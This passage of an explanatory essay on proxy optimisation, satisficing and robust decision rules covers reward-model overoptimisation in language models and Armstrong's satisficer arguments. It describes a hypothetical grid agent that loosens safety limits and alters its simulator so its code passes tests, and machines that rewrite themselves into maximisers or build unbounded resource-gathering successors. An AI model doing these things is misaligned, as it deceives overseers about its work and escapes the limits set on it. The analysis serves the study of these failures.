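bits of information about the true objective. Here q is the average value of pursuing the best goal chosen without information, plus half its standard deviation. The other quantity, p, is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. A small p raises the requirement because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible, and so has to provide for many alternatives.

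With V = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p at one in a million, the requirement is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A person who says which of two outcomes is better supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million such comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a software agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives. The claim that a safe proxy is out of reach depends on these figures, which are illustrations rather than measurements.

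The proof also assumes, unrealistically, that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this need not reduce the requirement much, because when one outcome in a group is impossible, similar ones probably are too.

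They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*. The agent now maximises

λ × expected proxy − distance from uninformed behaviour,

where a smaller λ keeps it closer to what an uninformed agent would do. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. However little information the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some λ above zero with which the agent does better than any uninformed one. This requires only that the best uninformed plans are not always equally good in the actual environment.

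So the same small amount of information can help a weak optimiser but be far too little for a strong one. But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and limit exist. It does not give a way to find them or show that every proxy is useful under a tight enough limit. The limit also differs from a target for the proxy, because it restricts how far the agent departs from uninformed behaviour. An agent told to stop at a target could still reach it by a very unusual plan.

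In one example, a software agent manages an electricity grid and has to reduce outages while passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The agent could take the same two steps to reach a modest target for outages.

### Experiments with learning systems

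Language models are convenient for testing these ideas because an experimenter can vary how hard a system optimises. In *best-of-N* selection, a model writes N responses, a second model trained on people's preferences scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large scoring model as the true objective and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised harder against the smaller models, the true score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model's behaviour and later levelled off or fell. In 2023 Karwowski and colleagues suggested stopping the optimisation early to avoid the decline.

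Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how the best result depends on the quality of the proxy. They used a model with 70 billion parameters as the true objective and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of responses. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with N as high as 8,192, and recorded the highest average true score it reached at any N.

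That peak rose approximately with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only 40%. The exact formula is less certain, because log M explained almost as much of the variation (99.0%) and did slightly better when the smallest proxy learned from noisy comparisons.

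Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the average gain in true score:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

σ is the standard deviation of true scores, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is now the share of responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, further optimisation cannot raise the limit. For best-of-N, K is log N − (N − 1)/N, so the number of responses worth sampling grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

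The limit levels off but does not fall. In the theory, the proxy is the posterior mean, which is the average true score given all the comparisons. Maximising a correct posterior mean more strongly cannot lower the expected true score, so a decline means that the proxy is not a correct posterior mean. Limited data alone can make further optimisation useless but cannot make it harmful.

The kind of error in a proxy determines how the true score changes as N, the number of responses to choose from, grows. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It ranks responses perfectly, so increasing N never lowers the expected true score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possibilities as N grows. The true score can improve throughout,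 decline throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

Their theorem allows at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative true score, but this is too general. Suppose a response that outscores a share x of all responses has a true value of x − x¹⁰ + x¹⁰⁰. The average true value under best-of-N is then

N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 10) + N/(N + 100).

This rises to 0.55 at N = 4, falls to 0.45 at about N = 26 and then climbs towards 1. Someone who stopped at the first decline would miss the best results. Such a curve needs an unusual proxy that is reliable at the very highest scores but misleading just below them. A single turning point is therefore plausible in many cases, but not guaranteed.

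A weakness of Aouad and colleagues' experiment is that its "true" score comes from another model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) avoids this by using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers can be checked. With several scoring models, the share of correct answers rose and then fell as N increased. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of unfamiliar responses, because those scores are the least certain.

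A proxy score can also rise substantially while the true objective stays the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a 2026 experiment by Wahi in which a change to a system's instructions raised the measured agreement of its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had copied the expected vocabulary and was no more precise at identifying defects.

Early stopping requires some information about the true objective. Aouad and colleagues could identify the best N because they had the true scores for every response, and Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing N uses a sample of them. Neth considers a less demanding version, in which the decision maker knows only whether things are getting better or worse and stops when they get worse. Even this can be difficult, because the harm may be delayed or have another cause. If a school cuts its untested subject, its test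 results will improve within a year, but its pupils may have left before anyone notices what they did not learn.

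## Maximising the probability of reaching a target

Stopping early assumes that each option has a single score. Often an option could turn out in several ways, and the decision maker has only a probability for each. The house seller who chose buyer E dealt with this by taking the offer most likely to bring in £300,000. In general, the rule is to choose the option with the highest value of

P(X ≥ T),

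where X is the option's uncertain outcome and T is the target. *Risks and rewards minimizing shortfall probability* credits A. D. Roy with suggesting this rule for investors in 1952.

### A fixed target

Suppose a theatre manager is choosing next season's production and thinks the profit from each candidate follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The chance of reaching the target T is then Φ((m − T)/s), so the manager should pick the production with the highest (m − T)/s. The table gives profits in thousands of pounds.

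| Production | Mean profit | Standard deviation | Chance of at least 50 | Chance of at least 65 | Chance of at least 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revival | 60 | 5 | 97.7% | 15.9% | 0.003% |
| New play | 65 | 20 | 77.3% | 50.0% | 22.7% |
| Musical | 55 | 40 | 55.0% | 40.1% | 26.6% |

The new play has the highest mean profit, but the manager chooses it only if the target is 65. With a target of 50, the manager chooses the revival, because its narrow spread keeps most outcomes above a target below the mean. With a target of 80, only a wide spread gives much chance of success, so the manager chooses the musical, which has the lowest mean profit of the three and an 8% chance of a loss.

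People seem to behave similarly. *Aspirations, Well-being, Risk-Aversion and Loss-Aversion* reports that people whose aspirations exceed their incomes are less risk-averse than people whose incomes exceed their aspirations. The comparison is between different people, so it does not show that raising someone's target would make them gamble.

### An uncertain target

Suppose the theatre needs the profit to pay next year's rent, and the landlord has not set it yet. The manager thinks £50,000, £65,000 and £80,000 are equally likely, whichever production the theatre stages. Each production's chance of covering the rent is the average of its last three columns, which is 37.9% for the revival, 50.0% for the new play and 40.6% for the musical.

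The manager could get the same answer without mentioning a target. Let a profit below 50 have a utility of 0, a profit from 50 up to 65 a utility of 1/3, a profit from 65 up to 80 a utility of 2/3, and a profit of 80 or more a utility of 1. The new play has a 27.3% chance of landing in each of the two middle ranges and a 22.7% chance of reaching 80, so its expected utility is 0.091 + 0.182 + 0.227 = 0.50.

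Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, show that this always works if the target is independent of the outcome. For a list of possible outcomes x,

P(X ≥ T) = Σ P(T ≤ x) P(X = x) = E[U(X)], where U(x) = P(T ≤ x).

The utility of an outcome is the probability that it would meet the target. Conversely, any bounded utility function that never falls as outcomes improve can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, giving it the form of a probability distribution for some target. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) extends the result to Leonard Savage's axioms, a standard set of conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty. If someone's choices obey the axioms, an observer cannot tell whether that person is maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target.

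The shape of the target's distribution determines the decision maker's attitude to risk. If the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between the worst and best possible outcomes, U is a straight line and the rule selects the option with the highest mean. If low targets are more likely than high ones, U flattens as outcomes improve, which makes the decision maker risk-averse. If the target is most likely to lie near the decision maker's present position, U is S-shaped, and the decision maker avoids risk above that position and seeks it below. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this pattern in prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose.

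Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer several interpretations of the uncertain target. It might be a minimum level of wealth that the person knows only roughly, or the value of walking away from the choice. They admit they find none of their interpretations completely convincing.

### Where the equivalence fails

Independence matters because a target can change with circumstances. Suppose high and low inflation are equally likely, and an investor needs a return of 10% if inflation is high but only 4% if it is low. Portfolio A returns 12% under high inflation and 5% under low inflation, while portfolio B returns 5% under high inflation and 12% under low inflation. Both have the same distribution of returns, so any utility function defined on returns alone ranks them equally. But A always meets the target, while B meets it only half the time.

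Bordley and LiCalzi suggest setting a separate target for each state of the world and averaging the chances of success. Alternatively, the investor can sometimes remove the dependence by redefining the outcome, for example by measuring both the return and the target after inflation.

*On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that the equivalence can also fail when outcomes have several attributes. Suppose a commuter is fully satisfied with either a car or a bus pass and gains nothing from having both. This utility cannot be expressed as the probability of meeting two targets, one for each attribute. For either item alone to always meet both targets, the car target would have to be met without a car and the bus-pass target without a bus pass. Having neither would then also count as success, even though the commuter needs one of them.

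With one attribute and an independent target, maximising the probability of reaching the target is equivalent to maximising expected utility. The decision maker still computes that expectation from the model, so using a target does not by itself protect against model error. Any protection has to come from the shape of the utility function that the target implies.

### How far an option misses

Maximising the probability of reaching a fixed target treats missing by £1 the same as missing by £1 million. In *Satisficing measures for analysis of risky positions* (2007), David Brown and Melvyn Sim proposed a broader family of scores, called *satisficing measures*, which score an option by X − T, the surplus of its outcome X over the target T. *Data-driven satisficing measure and ranking* (Huang, 2018) restates Brown and Sim's four conditions for these measures.

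- An option that is certain to reach the target gets the top score, usually 1.
- An option that is certain to miss it gets 0.
- An option that does at least as well as another in every circumstance scores at least as high.
- The score does not jump when every outcome improves by a vanishingly small amount.

The plain probability of success meets all four conditions, so they do not solve the problem. A narrower class of measures, which also reward diversification, does solve it. One of these measures uses *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), which is based on the average of the worst outcomes. The analyst finds the smallest share α for which the average of the worst α of outcomes reaches the target. The score is 1 − α, or 0 if the average of all outcomes is below the target.

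Suppose the theatre has a target of £50,000 and can sign one of two touring contracts.

| Contract | Possible profits | Chance of reaching the target | CVaR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% chance of £60,000, 5% chance of losing £100,000 | 95% | 0.20 |
| B | 90% chance of £60,000, 10% chance of £45,000 | 90% | 0.85 |

A is more likely to reach the target, but B scores much higher because its shortfall is small. The worst 15% of B's outcomes average exactly £50,000, whereas A reaches that average only over its worst 80%.

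Brown and Sim also present the score as a guarantee about expected performance when the probabilities are wrong. If no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as in the model, the expected outcome still reaches the target. For B, 1/α is about 6.7, so the chance of the poor outcome could rise from 10% to 67% before expected profit fell below £50,000. For A, 1/α is only 1.25, so expected profit falls below the target once the chance of the loss exceeds 6.25%.

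The guarantee applies to the average outcome rather than the chance of success, and holds only if the analyst has listed every outcome at its correct value. The CVaR score also cannot rank options when the target is ambitious, because every option with a mean below the target scores zero. Brown, De Giorgi and Sim (2012), in *Aspirational Preferences and Their Representation by Risk Measures*, study a wider class of preferences that favour diversification except, perhaps, among options the decision maker sufficiently dislikes, where they favour concentrating the risk. The decision maker can therefore still prefer to gamble when every option is poor.

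Huang shows how to calculate satisficing measures from observations when the distribution is unknown, and proves that the rankings approach the true ones as the sample grows. A small sample may not include the rare loss. If the theatre judged contract A by 20 past tours on the same terms, there would be a 36% chance that none of them had made the loss, and A would then get the top score on both measures.

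### When the probabilities are wrong

Probabilities of success are estimated, so choosing the option with the highest estimate brings the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten options each have a true success probability of 0.8, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard error of 0.1. The highest estimate averages about 0.8 + 1.54 × 0.1 = 0.95. The decision maker therefore expects a failure rate of about 5% when the true rate is 20%.

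An analyst would get a standard error of 0.1 by trying each option 16 times and recording the share of successes. Because that share cannot exceed 1, the average for the best of the ten is slightly lower, at 0.94. There is also a one in four chance that at least one option succeeds in all 16 trials.

The rule depends heavily on estimates of spread, which someone maximising the mean does not need. If the standard deviation of the revival's profit is £15,000 rather than £5,000, its chance of making at least £50,000 is 74.8%, and the new play is the better choice at 77.3%. The manager would have chosen wrongly even with an accurate estimate of every mean. The rule tends to select options whose spread the model underestimates when the target is below the means, and options whose spread it overestimates when the target is above them.

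The assumed shape of the distribution matters too. Roy's version of the rule used Chebyshev's inequality, which applies to any distribution with a given mean m and standard deviation s. If the target T is below the mean, the chance of missing it is at most s²/(m − T)². For the revival and a target of 50, this bound is 25/100, so the chance of success is at least 75%. The table's figure is 97.7% because it assumes a normal distribution.

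A fixed target does protect against one kind of error, the exaggeration of outcomes that already exceed it. Suppose a production has a 5% chance of moving to a larger theatre and earning £200,000, and someone types £2 million by mistake. The error adds £90,000 to the production's mean profit but does not change its chance of reaching £50,000. Someone maximising mean profit could easily pick the production because of this error, but someone maximising the chance of reaching £50,000 would not.

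### Do satisficers become maximisers?

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's 2011 blog post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* considers a machine that needs only enough *expected* utility to reach a target. If its utility is the number of paperclips it makes and its target is 9, it can stop when there is a 90% probability that it has made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. By contrast, an agent that maximises the probability of making at least nine is already a maximiser.

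Armstrong argues that the apparently more modest machine may also become a maximiser.

1. The machine accepts any action that brings its expected utility up to the target.
2. A maximiser with the same abilities achieves at least as much expected utility, because it takes the best decision every time.
3. If the machine has some strategy that reaches the target, it can therefore also reach the target by turning itself into a maximiser.
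4. If the strategy is complicated and self-modification is simple, self-modification is the easier route.

Armstrong notes an exception to the second step, since other agents might punish a maximiser for being one. The argument also shows only that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to the machine, not that the machine would prefer this to any other acceptable action. Armstrong agreed in the discussion below the post that a satisficer needs some way to break ties.

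A commenter, BruceyB, gave a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which misses the target. If she rewrote herself as a maximiser, she would refuse the 9 to get 10, and her expected total would be 9.

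Sally could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a complete plan before the toss and sticking to it, but it would be the same plan a maximiser would choose. The example depends on her target being the most anyone could expect from the game. With a target of 8.5, she could stay as she is. So a satisficer has to act like a maximiser when its target is the most it can achieve. Otherwise, its behaviour depends on how it chooses among acceptable actions.

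*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a different reason for concern. In a simple example, one choice can lead to either of two outcomes, and the other leads only to a third. The three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, in any of six orders. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 ends up with one of the first two outcomes two-thirds of the time, averaged over the six orders. The paper proves a general version of this result for several kinds of agent. In the example, even an agent that seeks the *lowest* utility ends up with one of those two outcomes in four of the six orders. The tendency arises with or without a target, because the first choice can lead to more outcomes.

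A different commenter pointed out another weakness of setting a target for expected utility. The machine would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. If paperclips beyond the ninth had no value, the same gamble would be almost worthless. A target for expected utility can therefore be met through tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, which are among the hardest numbers to estimate.

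### The cost of more certainty

Armstrong remarks that a machine that valued only its first nine paperclips would "obsessively count" the ones it had made. Suppose it has counted ten, with a 1% chance that the count is wrong and it has fewer than nine. A recount would reduce that chance to 0.1%, another to 0.01%, and so on. Each recount raises the probability of success, so the machine has a reason to keep counting and to acquire whatever it needs to do so.

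This argument assumes that success is never quite certain, that the machine incurs no penalty for effort, and that no other effect of its effort counts. The first assumption is usually realistic, but the other two seldom hold for people. If the theatre's target is for profit after costs, a manager who spends £20,000 on advertising to make success more certain has £20,000 less towards the target. A machine told only to make nine paperclips has no such reason to limit its effort.

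#### A cap on the required probability

The designer could let the machine stop once its estimated probability of success reaches, for example, 95%. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) shows why this threshold has to be below 100%. A learner that requires certainty that an option is good enough never stops exploring, but one that accepts a chance δ of being wrong can settle on an acceptable option after a number of trials that grows with log(1/δ). Reducing δ from 1% to 0.1% takes about 50% more trials, and reducing it to one in a million takes three times the original number.

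*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) applies such limits to several events at once. A designer can require each desirable event to have a probability of at least α < 1 and each undesirable event to have a probability of at most β > 0. A delivery robot might need a 95% chance of delivering a parcel and no more than a 1% chance of hurting anyone. The decision then takes some side effects into account, if the designer has thought of them and some plan meets all the limits.

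A cap removes the reason to seek estimated probabilities of success above it, but does not make the estimates accurate. In the earlier example, where every option has a true success probability of 0.8, each estimate has a 6.7% chance of reaching 0.95. With ten options, there is a 50% chance that at least one estimate reaches 0.95. A machine that keeps looking until it finds such an option will examine about 15 on average and then accept one that fails 20% of the time.

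#### A cost of effort

If the designer penalises the machine for effort, it stops when the penalty for another recount exceeds the recount's value. Suppose success is worth 1,000 units and each recount carries a penalty of 1 unit. The first recount reduces the doubt by 0.9 percentage points, which is worth 9 units. The second is worth only 0.9 units, so the machine stops after one recount. If success is worth a million units, it stops after four.

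The charge for each recount has to account for every effect that matters. If recounting uses electricity that a hospital needs and the designer leaves this out, the machine will recount too often. It can also recount too often if the recounts share a flaw. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a faulty counter is hiding a shortage. After four recounts, the machine calculates the chance of a shortage as one in a million, but the true chance is still about one in 1,000, and the last two recounts did almost nothing to reduce it.

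#### Stopping once the target is met

The simplest reply is to have the machine stop acting when it reaches the target. But if the machine can never be certain it has done so, the designer still has to decide how sure it must be before stopping, which again means choosing a cap. The machine may also never stop if the target is out of reach.

*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* studies a learning rule that can perform poorly when the target is too high. The rule values each action by multiplying its share of past trials by its average surplus or shortfall against the target. Suppose two actions average 0.6 and 0.4. With a target of 0.5, the learner settles on the first. With a target of 0.8, both actions fall short, and each one's penalty grows with its share of past trials, so the learner keeps switching and ends up taking the worse action about a third of the time.

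Stopping also does not undo what the machine did beforehand. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that an easy way to reach a target may be to build a second machine that gathers resources without limit, which could carry on after the first had stopped. Requiring that the expected result never fall below the target again is not enough either. When this was suggested, Armstrong replied that the machine would blind itself or switch itself off, because its estimate could not fall if no new information arrived.

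## Choosing the option that tolerates the most error

A planner who uses robust goal programming has to state in advance how wrong the coefficients might be. Under *info-gap theory*, which the engineer Ben-Haim developed for decisions with little information, the decision maker sets a target and works out how wrong the model can be before each option misses it. The decision maker then picks the option that tolerates the largest error, a rule Ben-Haim calls *robust satisficing*.

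The analysis needs a target, a best estimate of each uncertain quantity, and a family of error sets. There is one set for each value of a number h, called the *horizon of uncertainty*. When h is zero, the set contains only the best estimates. As h grows, the sets widen, each containing all the smaller ones. There is no upper limit on h, and the analyst does not assign probabilities to the possibilities in the sets. An option's *robustness* is the largest h at which the option still meets the target under every possibility in the set.

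### Working out robustness

Suppose a town is choosing between two water sources. V is a source's estimated daily supply, s is the scale of the error in that estimate, and T is the supply the town needs. At horizon h, the true supply could be anything from V − hs to V + hs.

1. The worst supply in the set is V − hs.
2. The source is sure to meet the target at that horizon if V − hs ≥ T.
3. The largest h that satisfies this condition is

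robustness = (V − T) / s,

or zero if V is below T.

Source A is a new borehole with an estimated supply of 10 million litres a day and an error scale of 4. Source B is an old reservoir with an estimate of 8 and a scale of 1.

| Target | Robustness of A | Robustness of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 7.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 3.00 |

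The model's best outcome is 10 million litres, and with that target even A has no robustness, because the slightest overestimate would leave the town short. The town can gain robustness only by lowering its target, and each extra unit means accepting 4 million litres less from A but only 1 million less from B. The two options are equally robust where (10 − T)/4 = 8 − T, at a target of about 7.33 million litres. The town therefore prefers A above that target and B below it.

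This reversal depends on the scales. With a target of 7, A's supply could fall 3 million litres below its estimate and still meet the target, while B's could fall only 1 million. The town still prefers B because, on these scales, an error of 4 million litres in A is comparable with an error of 1 million in B. If both sources had the same scale, A would be more robust at every target below 10, and robust satisficing would lead to the same choice as maximising the estimate.

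### Which errors the sets include

The method can handle wrong coefficients, which shrinkage does not correct. In the earlier road example, the model gave travel time too much weight, so it scored Scheme A at 70 and Scheme B at 65 when their true values were 50 and 55. Suppose the agency needs a score of at least 55 and doubts only the weight on travel time. Scheme A saves 40 units of time and B saves 20, so an error of h in the weight changes A's score by 40h and B's by 20h. Robustness is the largest error a scheme can tolerate and still meet the target, which is 15/40 for A and 10/20 for B. The agency therefore picks B, whose true value of 55 meets the target.

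The agency makes the right choice only because it doubted the right weight.

| Weight in doubt | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | Scheme chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 0.38 | 0.50 | B |
| Accidents | 1.50 | 0.29 | A |
| Both, by the same amount | 0.30 | 0.18 | A |

If the agency thinks every weight could be wrong by the same percentage, the error scale is proportional to the score, and robustness is proportional to 1 − T/V, where T is the target and V is the scheme's score. This ranks the schemes in the same order as their scores, so an analyst who is equally doubtful about every weight chooses the same scheme as a maximiser. None of these figures reflect the peace of the village, which the model omits.

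The most robust choice also depends on the shape of the error sets. Suppose the town can split its budget between the two water sources, and each supplies water in proportion to its share. If both estimates can be as wrong as h allows at the same time, no split is more robust than the better single source. Splitting the budget helps if the sets instead limit the combined error, by dividing each error by its own scale and requiring the squares of the results to add up to at most h². With a target of 7, spending 16% on A and 84% on B gives a robustness of 1.25, compared with 1 for B alone.

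### When robustness matches the probability of success

Ben-Haim argues that the more robust option is often also more likely to reach the target. He calls this the *proxy property*, because robustness then stands in for the probability of success. "Proxy" here does not refer to the score used to compare options.

In his simplest example, an option's true value follows a normal distribution centred on its estimate, with a standard deviation of c times its error scale. The probability of reaching the target is then

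Φ(robustness / c).

The analyst does not need to know c as long as it is the same for every option. With a target of 7 and c = 1, the probabilities are 77% for source A and 84% for source B. With c = 2, they fall to 65% and 69%, but B is still ahead. The same result holds for other distributions if the errors of all the options have the same shape after the analyst divides each by its scale. In the December 2024 lecture *The optimizer's curse*, Ben-Haim concludes that a decision maker can maximise the probability of success "without knowing probability distributions".

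The decision maker still has to know how the spreads compare. If source B's standard deviation is 3 rather than 1, and source A's is 4, B's probability of supplying 7 million litres falls to 63%. A's probability is still 77%, although A is the less robust option. Ben-Haim proves that the proxy property holds exactly when the error sets and the true distribution satisfy a condition he calls *coherence*. In one of his examples where the property fails, changing the decision narrows the true distribution but widens the error sets.

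Correct scales are not enough either, because the normal example also assumes that the true value is centred on the estimate. This rules out the optimizer's curse, but when options come from a class with a known average, an estimate above that average is usually too high.

The two projects from the discussion of shrinkage show how this can mislead. Project A had an estimate of 100 with noise of 30, and B had an estimate of 90 with noise of 10. They came from a class with an average true value of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. With a target of 88, A's robustness is 0.4 and B's is 0.2, so robust satisficing selects A. But given the estimates and the class, A has a 17% chance of reaching 88 and B has a 33% chance.

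At targets below 85, the rule selects the same option as shrinkage, B, but doesn't need the class average to do so. This partly answers Ben-Haim's complaint that nobody knows where to get a prior. But an analyst who wrongly thinks A's estimate is as reliable as B's will pick A under either method.

### The case for robustness as a standard of rational choice

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) argue in *What Makes a Good Decision* that even someone with unlimited powers of calculation should sometimes use robust satisficing, because the information needed to maximise does not exist. Simon's satisficer, by contrast, settles for less because finding the best option takes too much calculation.

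Their main example is a 17-year-old choosing among several colleges. The standard advice is to list what matters, weight each item, score every college on each one and pick the college with the highest total. They argue against relying on this method.

1. The scores may be wrong, and so may the weights, because the student's interests may change.
2. The student also has to predict how it will feel to attend each college, and people predict their own feelings badly.
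3. Some influences, such as a roommate or the departure of a good professor, are so uncertain that the student cannot give them meaningful probabilities or even list them all.
4. Without meaningful probabilities, the student cannot calculate which college has the highest expected utility.
5. The student can still decide what would be good enough, and ask which college would stay good enough under the widest range of errors.

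They apply the same reasoning to retirement savings. Someone who wants $1 million at retirement can look for the investment strategy that would produce it under the widest range of conditions, rather than the one with the highest expected return.

Schwartz and colleagues argue that step 5 does not bring probabilities back in, using a comparison between two American colleges, Brown and Swarthmore. If Brown has three relevant biologists and Swarthmore has one, Brown can lose more of them and still satisfy a student of field biology, and the student can know this without estimating how likely any of them is to leave.

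The comparison works only if a departure from one college is equivalent to a departure from the other. If Brown's three biologists work as a team and a rival university might hire all three together, Brown is no safer than Swarthmore. To decide how to count departures, the student has to judge which events are comparable, and that judgement supplies much of the information a probability would.

Another objection is that robustness could be part of the utility function, which would make the robust satisficer a maximiser. Schwartz and colleagues answer that the enlarged function would still rest on a model that could be wrong in unknown ways, so the decision maker should also ask how robust the choice is to errors in that model. They deny that this leads to an endless regress, but add that people have to be willing to judge what they know and what they don't.

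A more modest argument for robustness applies when options look almost equally good. Several excellent colleges may differ in quality by less than the uncertainty about any one of them, yet some may suit a student much better than others if the student's plans change. By choosing the most robust of these colleges, the student gives up little quality, even if the argument about probabilities fails.

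### A worst case close to the estimate

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher at the University of Melbourne, has been info-gap theory's most persistent critic. Ben-Haim had described the theory as radically different from existing theories of decision under uncertainty. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, proves that it is a special case of *maximin*, a rule Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. Under maximin, the decision maker picks the option whose worst outcome is best. For example, they would choose an envelope containing either $201 or $202 over one that might contain $500 million or only $2.

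In the proof, Sniedovich treats the decision as a choice of both an option and a horizon h. The payoff is h if the option meets the target and zero if it doesn't, and the decision maker assumes the worst error within the horizon. If the town needs 7 million litres, choosing source B with h = 1 guarantees a payoff of 1. With h = 1.2, B's supply could fall to 6.8 million litres, which would make the payoff zero. Source A guarantees at most 0.75. Maximin therefore selects B with a horizon of 1, the same answer as robust satisficing. *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* adds that the robustness measure is equivalent to the established *radius of stability*.

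One researcher who had published papers using info-gap theory came to share these doubts, describing in a letter posted by Gelman (2009) a "growing unease" that it was a variant of existing methods. Wintle and colleagues, quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) on Sniedovich's website, describe the connection to maximin more favourably. They write that info-gap theory generalises maximin by finding the worst outcome at each of a series of widening horizons.

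The usual reply is that info-gap and maximin differ in practice. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB with HIV-prevalence* argues that maximin requires a known worst case, which analysts often cannot describe, while info-gap theory requires only an acceptable outcome. A town using maximin has to fix h first. At h = 0.5, the worst supplies are 8 from A and 7.5 from B, so it picks A. At h = 1, they are 6 and 7, so it picks B. A town that knows how much water it needs, but not how wrong its estimates could be, will find info-gap easier to use because it starts from the target.

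This is a good reply to the charge that info-gap theory offers nothing useful beyond maximin, although it does not show that the theory is radically new. Sniedovich's other objection is more damaging. The analysis starts from the best estimate and works outwards, so it examines only errors close to that estimate. When uncertainty is severe, the estimate may be badly wrong, and what happens near it may not matter.

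Suppose the town has to build a treatment plant, and its best estimate of future demand is 50 units. A small plant is acceptable if demand is between 40 and 60, and a large plant is acceptable if demand is above 45. The small plant has a robustness of 10 and the large one 5, so the town builds the small plant. But if demand could be anything from 0 to 100, the small plant is acceptable over 20% of the range and the large one over 55%.

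Extending the range to 1,000 would not change either robustness figure. Sniedovich proves the general result that once the possible range extends slightly beyond the robustness of the best option, enlarging the range further has no effect on the result. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) uses this to criticize Schwartz and colleagues, who recommend the choice that succeeds under the widest range of conditions. The robustness formula measures the distance from the estimate to the nearest failure, not the range of conditions under which a choice succeeds.

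The most robust option can also change with the estimate. If the town had estimated demand at 60, the small plant would have had no robustness and the large one would have had a robustness of 15. In Sniedovich's example, an investor divides money between two assets and needs a return of 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust portfolio puts 60% in the first asset. If both estimates are 20, it puts half in each, and its robustness is nearly twice as high. Sniedovich asks why anyone who is severely uncertain about the returns should trust one pair of estimates over the other.

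He concludes that the theory's supporters face a dilemma. If the estimate is good enough that the errors near it matter most, the uncertainty is not severe. If the estimate is poor, an option's robustness near it is not a reason to choose that option.

Hayes, Barry and colleagues raise a similar objection in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (2013), published in an ecology journal. They argue that info-gap studies appeal to plausibility in an ad hoc way that contradicts the theory's core premise (quoted in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, 2013, another page on Sniedovich's website). Analysts who cannot judge how large an error is plausible have no basis for calling a robustness of 1 reassuring. Hayes and colleagues want future users to explain why the method should give insight in their particular case, not just claim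 that it deals with severe uncertainty.

Supporters can avoid the dilemma by claiming less. A hydrologist may be unable to give a probability distribution for a borehole's supply but still have good reason to think a small error is more likely than a large one. The distance to the nearest failure is then useful information. But Schwartz and colleagues say their method makes no claim about probabilities, and the hydrologist's belief is a claim about probabilities, though a vague one. If the hydrologist had no reason to trust the estimate more than any other figure, Sniedovich's objection would be decisive.

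### Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds

Planners can avoid relying on one estimate by testing each plan in many possible futures. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, do this in *Robust Decision Making*. They run a computer model many times with different assumptions and look for plans that do reasonably well across the runs.

In 2000 David Robalino and Lempert used the approach to compare a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two. They built a model of many energy users, assembled 1,611 plausible combinations of its parameters and identified the five parameters that mattered most. They then scored each policy by its *regret*, which is how far it fell short of the best policy in the same future. They found that the combination could do better than the tax alone if energy users had varied preferences and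 the technologies either offered increasing returns to scale or gave adopters a chance to learn about them.

In *Tough enough*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask whether robust satisficing is a sound rule for such long-term policies. They study Lempert's approach and set info-gap theory aside. They see little direct evidence of long-run success, because the methods are recent and the policies would take decades to show their full effects. They therefore mainly assess whether the reasoning behind the rule is convincing.

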